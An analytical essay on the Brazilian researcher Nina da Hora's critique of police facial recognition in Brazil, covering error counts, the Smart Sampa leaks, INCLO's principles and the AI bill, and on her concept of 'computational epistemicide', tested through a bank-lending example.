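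Failures are harder to count than arrests because the police don't publicize them. A Rio battalion posted three successes on social media in March and April 2024, around the time of a wrongful stop. When reporters asked about that stop, the force replied that it had found no record of an alert, according to Brasil de Fato. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reported that CESeC had documented 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025. Because that count is a minimum, dividing it by the number of arrests would give a misleadingly low error rate.

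São Paulo's latest problem is data security rather than accuracy. Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026) reports that restricted Smart Sampa data were exposed online for about 11 months, and Bolina's *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP* (2026) counts two leaks. According to Crítica's *Nunes diz que vazamento no Smart Sampa foi por falha humana* (2026), the mayor blamed human error, suspended an official and ordered staff to log in with facial recognition. Better security might have prevented the leaks, but they still strengthen da Hora's argument about oversight, because São Paulo took most of a year to close a leak and is therefore a poor judge of its own safeguards.

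### Conditions for a tool that should not exist

The Instituto da Hora and Conectas produced the 2025 Portuguese edition of INCLO's report, which sets out 18 principles for police use of facial recognition, and da Hora helped revise the translation. Publishing conditions for police use seems odd if da Hora wants a ban. The institute endorsed and translated the principles, which INCLO's members had drafted in 2023 and 2024.

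The two organisations address the difficulty in their preface, where they write that the police should not use facial recognition and that its risks outweigh any possible benefit. In its introduction, INCLO also calls for a ban and presents the principles as minimum standards for places where the police already use the technology. This resembles da Hora's harm mitigation on social networks, except that here the organisations want facial recognition to disappear.

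The conditions would also end most current police use of facial recognition in Brazil. INCLO would prohibit facial recognition on any video, live or recorded, which would rule out matching faces on Smart Sampa's street cameras. Police could still search with a photograph, but only under a specific law and with a judge's prior approval. In an emergency, they could seek approval up to 48 hours after the search. The law would have to forbid police to identify peaceful protesters. Police would also have to abandon a new use if an assessment found that it produced racially biased results.

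A match alone could never justify questioning or arresting anyone, nor could a match confirmed by a witness. The second rule is sensible because software that searches for the closest face will sometimes find an innocent person who looks very like the culprit, and a witness is likely to make the same mistake. Brazilian police already have trouble with witnesses. Fundação Heinrich Böll's *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2023) distinguishes facial recognition from showing victims an album of suspects, which it calls one of the main causes of judicial error, and a ban on the software would not end that practice.

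The positions are therefore consistent, but publishing conditions is politically risky. Legislators could adopt the easy ones, such as annual reports, drop the prohibition on video and say they had followed the advice of civil-liberties groups. The preface guards against this by stating the demand for a ban outright, though legislators who want a compromise may well skip it.

### Brazil's AI bill

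The Senate received PL 2338/2023, a general bill on artificial intelligence, in 2023. Senators passed it on 10 December 2024, with rules that depend on how much risk a system poses, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The Senate's version prohibits live remote biometric identification in public places but exempts several uses, including the recapture of fugitives and the execution of arrest warrants, which São Paulo boasts about. If the Chamber of Deputies keeps the exemptions, the bill would partly fill the legal gap da Hora complains about, but by authorising much of what they want to ban.

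The Chamber has been slow to act on the bill, which it received in March 2025. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation. In June 2026 the Chamber's president said a vote depended on agreement with the Senate, and the rapporteur was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By July the vote had been postponed until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. There was no news of a vote by early December.

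## From algorithmic racism to computational epistemicide

Da Hora's case against facial recognition is mainly about its use by the police. In 2025 they published a much broader criticism, that automated systems erase ways of knowing and living, and called this "computational epistemicide". Da Hora had already blamed society, rather than faulty software alone, in their undergraduate thesis.

### What da Hora already thought in 2021

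Da Hora drew on work in law, design and the social sciences for the thesis, and wrote in its abstract that algorithmic racism "is not a technical problem, but a structural one". Following the scholar Simone Browne, they traced facial recognition back to slavery in the United States, where slaveholders branded people and the law treated dark skin as evidence of slave status. They also discussed Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who coined the word "eugenics" and who superimposed photographs of convicts in an unsuccessful attempt to find a typical criminal face.

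Two remarks in the thesis anticipate much of the later concept without using the word "epistemicide". Da Hora complained that early programmers had translated human understanding of faces into formulas, and so limited facial analysis to what the formulas could express. Citing the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro, they also wrote that universities had treated Black people as a source to study rather than as authorities who speak and write.

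In 2021, however, da Hora had a different remedy in mind and hoped for mitigation. They wanted non-white people to lead the redesign of technology, and they planned to keep building a database of racist words used to label training images. They wrote of the need to "hack" possible routes to mitigation. The profile that Geledés republished in March 2022 has the same hopeful verb in its headline, "Nina da Hora hacks racism and transforms computing", although an editor may well have chosen it.

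By 2025 da Hora had lost faith in most attempts to repair AI systems. Their essay "Contra a métrica do mundo" ("Against the Metric of the World"), published that year in Fundação Itaú's *Futuros possíveis*, the special issue of SSIR Brasil, argues that nobody can "fix" a system whose basic purpose is to predict and perpetuate existing patterns of power. Fairness metrics and more diverse data don't change that purpose. Da Hora says the concept grew out of their master's research.

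### Where the word comes from

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos was using "epistemicide" by the mid-1990s to mean the destruction of peoples' knowledge under colonial rule. One example is the suppression of African languages, which da Hora described in 2023 when introducing Ghana NLP. Carneiro, a founder of Geledés, took up the word in a 2005 doctoral thesis and shifted its focus from knowledge to the people who hold it. In Carneiro's sense, a racist society commits epistemicide when it refuses to treat Black people as knowers, and so makes them a "non-being". A school can do this to a pupil without suppressing any books or languages.

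Da Hora follows Carneiro more closely than Santos, and also credits Angela Figueiredo, who wrote about epistemicide from a feminist perspective. *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga* ("Images That a Machine Reads, Worlds That It Erases") (da Hora, 2026) defines computational epistemicide as the process in which technical choices about data sets, model designs, metrics and thresholds "participate" in a long history of destroying and ranking knowledge, memories and forms of existence, especially those of Black, Indigenous and peripheral people. It refers readers to the 2025 essay for a fuller account. The word "participate" is loose, because a choice can participate in such a history by destroying something or merely by resembling earlier choices that did.

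### One loan application, four layers

Da Hora divides computational epistemicide into four layers: data collection and categories, modelling and representation, metrics and optimisation, and governance and infrastructure. In the 2025 essay, da Hora returns to bank lending several times. They don't take it through the layers in order, but the example fits all four.

The essay includes the standard description of machine learning. Given past cases (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the training procedure searches a set of possible rules for the rule h with the smallest average loss:

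(1/n) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

For a bank, x is what it recorded about a past borrower, y is whether that person repaid, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

**Data collection and categories.** The bank decides what goes into x and y. An applicant may have paid into a neighbourhood savings club for ten years without missing a month, but if the bank has no category for savings clubs, it can't learn from her record. Da Hora writes that such absences sometimes result from design rather than error. The bank also learns y only for people it lent to. If it has refused most applicants from her district, it has little evidence about whether they would repay, and further refusals add none. Da Hora describes a related spiral in which an algorithm refuses a young Black man a student loan, he has less chance of escaping poverty, and his poverty then seems to confirm the label "high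 risk".

**Modelling and representation.** The model represents the applicant as a vector, a list of numbers for things like schooling, postcode and credit history. Da Hora calls this an act of epistemic violence because it treats those features as relevant and discards networks of solidarity. Postcode is the most persuasive example. In a segregated city it reveals a good deal about race, so a bank can leave race out of the model and still lend along racial lines.

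**Metrics and optimisation.** Da Hora argues that systems minimise deviation from the statistical norm and thereby penalise people who know and live differently. The formula doesn't quite do that, because L measures the gap between a prediction and an outcome. An unusual borrower whose outcome is predicted correctly adds nothing to the loss. But averaging favours large groups. Suppose that 9,500 past borrowers live in the city centre and 500 on the outskirts. One rule gives wrong predictions for 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 675 people. Another is wrong about 6% and 25%, or 695 people. Minimising the average loss selects the first rule, which makes 20 fewer mistakes overall but 75 more about people on the outskirts. A bank could correct this particular harm technically, by giving the smaller group more weight.

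**Governance and infrastructure.** The issue here is who holds the data, who profits and who hears appeals. Da Hora points out that a rejected applicant has nobody to explain her circumstances to, and that refusing Black and poor customers can be profitable in the short run. In da Hora's view, publishing the method wouldn't help much, because a bank that shows how heavily it relies on postcode may only make its refusals easier to defend.

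Some of the essay's other arguments depend on analogy. Da Hora notes that gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a model in small steps, and infers that it is incompatible with abrupt social change. But those steps adjust numbers inside a model, and a bank could use the resulting model to change its lending overnight. The history of statistics is a better argument, since Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher all promoted eugenics while developing methods that people still use. That history is a reason to check the assumptions behind those methods, but it doesn't show what a given model does. Some statistical methods also have other origins. Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares, the basis of modern regression, in 1805 to calculate the orbits of comets.

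### Biased data, unequal errors and erasure

The savings-club example also distinguishes da Hora's concept from three others. One is epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging somebody as a knower, for instance by doubting a witness because of her race.

| Concept | What it would mean for the applicant | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data | The bank's records include too few people like her | Compare the records with the population |
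| Unequal error rates | The model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from her group more often | Compare mistakes across groups |
| Epistemic injustice | A loan officer doubts her account because of who she is | Give officers the same account from different applicants |
| Computational epistemicide | The bank adopts a system with no place for what her savings club knows, and stops accepting the club's word | Compare what the bank accepted before and after |

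Computational epistemicide is probably best understood as a kind of epistemic injustice that doesn't require any individual to be prejudiced, because designers have already decided what can count as evidence.

The before-and-after comparison matters because erasing knowledge is different from ignoring it. If loan officers never listened to savings clubs, the software has continued an old omission. To show erasure, a researcher would need to find knowledge that an institution once accepted and show that it stopped accepting it because of automation. Da Hora offers no such case. A box printed with the 2025 essay lists refused mortgages, lost benefits and self-reinforcing "high risk" labels, but names no bank or public agency.

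The images essay is easier to test. Da Hora distinguishes three kinds of image. Training images teach a model what is normal. Operational images, a category they take from the filmmaker Harun Farocki, guide an action such as steering a missile or sending a patrol, often without a human viewer. Platform images are the selfies, memes and protest videos that compete for attention on social networks. Da Hora says that platforms may show footage of police violence less prominently in the name of users' "well-being", and that nudity filters may treat Black bodies more strictly. Researchers could check both claims by posting matched images and comparing their reach and removal rates. Da Hora refers to critical studies of platforms here but doesn't name any.

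They add that epistemicide happens both when a system misrecognises faces and when it doesn't treat certain faces as recognisable at all. The 2021 thesis gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, whose face-tracking software didn't work on her until she put on a white mask. Whether this is a harm depends on the setting. Someone who needs a facial check to collect a benefit is harmed if the software can't find her face, but a protester under a police camera may prefer not to be detected.

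### Could better data prevent it?

Da Hora thinks not, and their best evidence is police records. Those records depend on where commanders send patrols, who officers stop and who they let off with a warning. A model trained on them predicts where the police will act, and a larger sample from the same patrols would only make it better at predicting that. A different source might still help. Victim surveys, for example, count some crimes that the police never hear about.

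A more serious problem is that the concept includes two complaints that no data set could satisfy at once. The harm under data collection is leaving out community experience, but including it would require turning people into vectors, which is the harm under representation. If the bank ignores the savings club, it erases what the club knows, but if it adds a column for months paid, it reduces a relationship of trust to a number.

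Da Hora's proposals suggest a solution in which communities control data about themselves and have a right "not to be computed". The club's members could then decide whether the bank sees their records. This demand is coherent, but it makes control the main issue and vectors secondary.

### Frankenstein and the face

Da Hora applies the concept most thoroughly to facial recognition. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a paper for a June 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, compares the software's method to the way Victor Frankenstein takes bodies apart and stitches the pieces into a creature. The stages are much the same as in the thesis, but da Hora now describes what each one discards. Cropping removes the body and its surroundings. Marking the eyes, nose and mouth treats the face as fixed, though age, illness and mood keep changing it. Alignment forces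 it into a standard pose, which da Hora calls the "canonical face". The software then turns the face into a vector and tests whether the distance between two vectors is below a threshold, which replaces the question of whether two pictures show the same person.

Their illustration starts with a street scene of about 2 million pixel values, reduces a face in it to a vector of 512 numbers and ends with a single similarity score. Da Hora gives the compression from the aligned face to the vector as roughly 4,000 to 1, but that is the ratio for the whole scene. The aligned face has 12,544 pixels, so the ratio is about 25 to 1, or 74 to 1 counting three colour values per pixel. The process also doesn't have to destroy anything, because the police can keep the original picture.

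Da Hora accepts that people still recognise one another by other means. She claims that institutions give the vector more authority than those means, which sounds more like demoting other ways of knowing than killing them. The wrongful stop of Gildeane Santos in Aracaju fits this weaker claim fairly well. As da Hora would predict, the police believed the software over Santos's protests, but they accepted her identity card as proof that the match was wrong.

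One of the two objections the paper answers is that surveillance makes Black people too visible for it to make sense to speak of erasure. Da Hora replies that a person can be watched constantly and still have no say in how others define her. This is convincing because epistemicide, as Carneiro uses the term, doesn't require people to be unseen.

The other question is whether standardising a face is harmful in itself or only because the standard favours white faces. Da Hora rejects the choice. They concede that a thermometer would be violent if standardising were always harmful, and that better data would solve the problem if the standard were merely skewed. They argue that nobody can standardise faces from outside a racial order that already determines who is easily recognised. But the same is true of other instruments. Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, tend to read too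 high on dark skin, and the sensible response is to build better ones. A phone that unlocks for its owner also turns a face into a vector, and it's hard to see whom that wrongs. The police camera is different because the police use it on people who can't refuse.

So "computational epistemicide" adds more to "algorithmic racism" in some cases than in others. It gives a reason to object to a system that makes equally few mistakes about everyone, if people must submit to it and can't challenge its terms. It also covers losses that a count of racial outcomes could miss, such as a savings club's loss of standing with a bank. It adds less when police stop a Black woman because of a false match, since "algorithmic racism" already covers the data, the design and the institution at fault.

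### How the argument changes with the audience

In November 2025, between the two essays, da Hora published *Recognition under suspicion* with the anthropologist Marisol Marini and the computer scientist Sandra Avila (Marini, da Hora and Avila, 2025). They object to reducing ethics to a technology's direct, visible effects, and want anthropologists and computer scientists to examine together how developers produce knowledge. They draw on actor-network theory, which counts objects as well as people among the things that shape events. This is in tension with the 2023 talk, in which da Hora objected to treating the algorithm almost as an entity. The two can be reconciled, since "agency" in actor-network theory means making a difference to what happens and doesn't require intentions. Still, a company could use that vocabulary to spread the blame.

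Da Hora's emphasis varies across pieces for general audiences. The magazine essay is sweeping but hopeful, and compares code to a text that people can rewrite. In the English-language feature from late 2025, the reporter chose three passages about error rates, policing and protest, none of which mentions erasure. By June 2026, da Hora was warning an audience of specialists that treating unequal error rates as the main problem risks "mistaking symptoms for structure". The reporter's selection may account for some of the contrast, and the older argument is also much easier to explain in a sentence.

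The 2026 paper also has the firmest remedy, abolition, by which da Hora means refusing to let institutions base rights or access on facial vectors. The proposed alternatives are digital credentials that people hold themselves, communities that vouch for their members, and in-person checks. These could work for someone claiming a benefit, but they would not help find a fugitive, who does not want to prove who he is.

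Both the thesis and the paper discuss Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit. In the 2021 thesis, da Hora mistakenly listed him among protesters whom police wrongly arrested after the Black Lives Matter demonstrations of 2020. The police had arrested him in January 2020 over a theft from a shop. In the 2026 paper, da Hora describes how Williams told an officer that he wasn't the man in the surveillance picture, and the officer replied, "The computer says it's you." The thesis used his arrest to warn about what the police can do with a collection of faces, while the paper focuses on how his own denial carried no weight.
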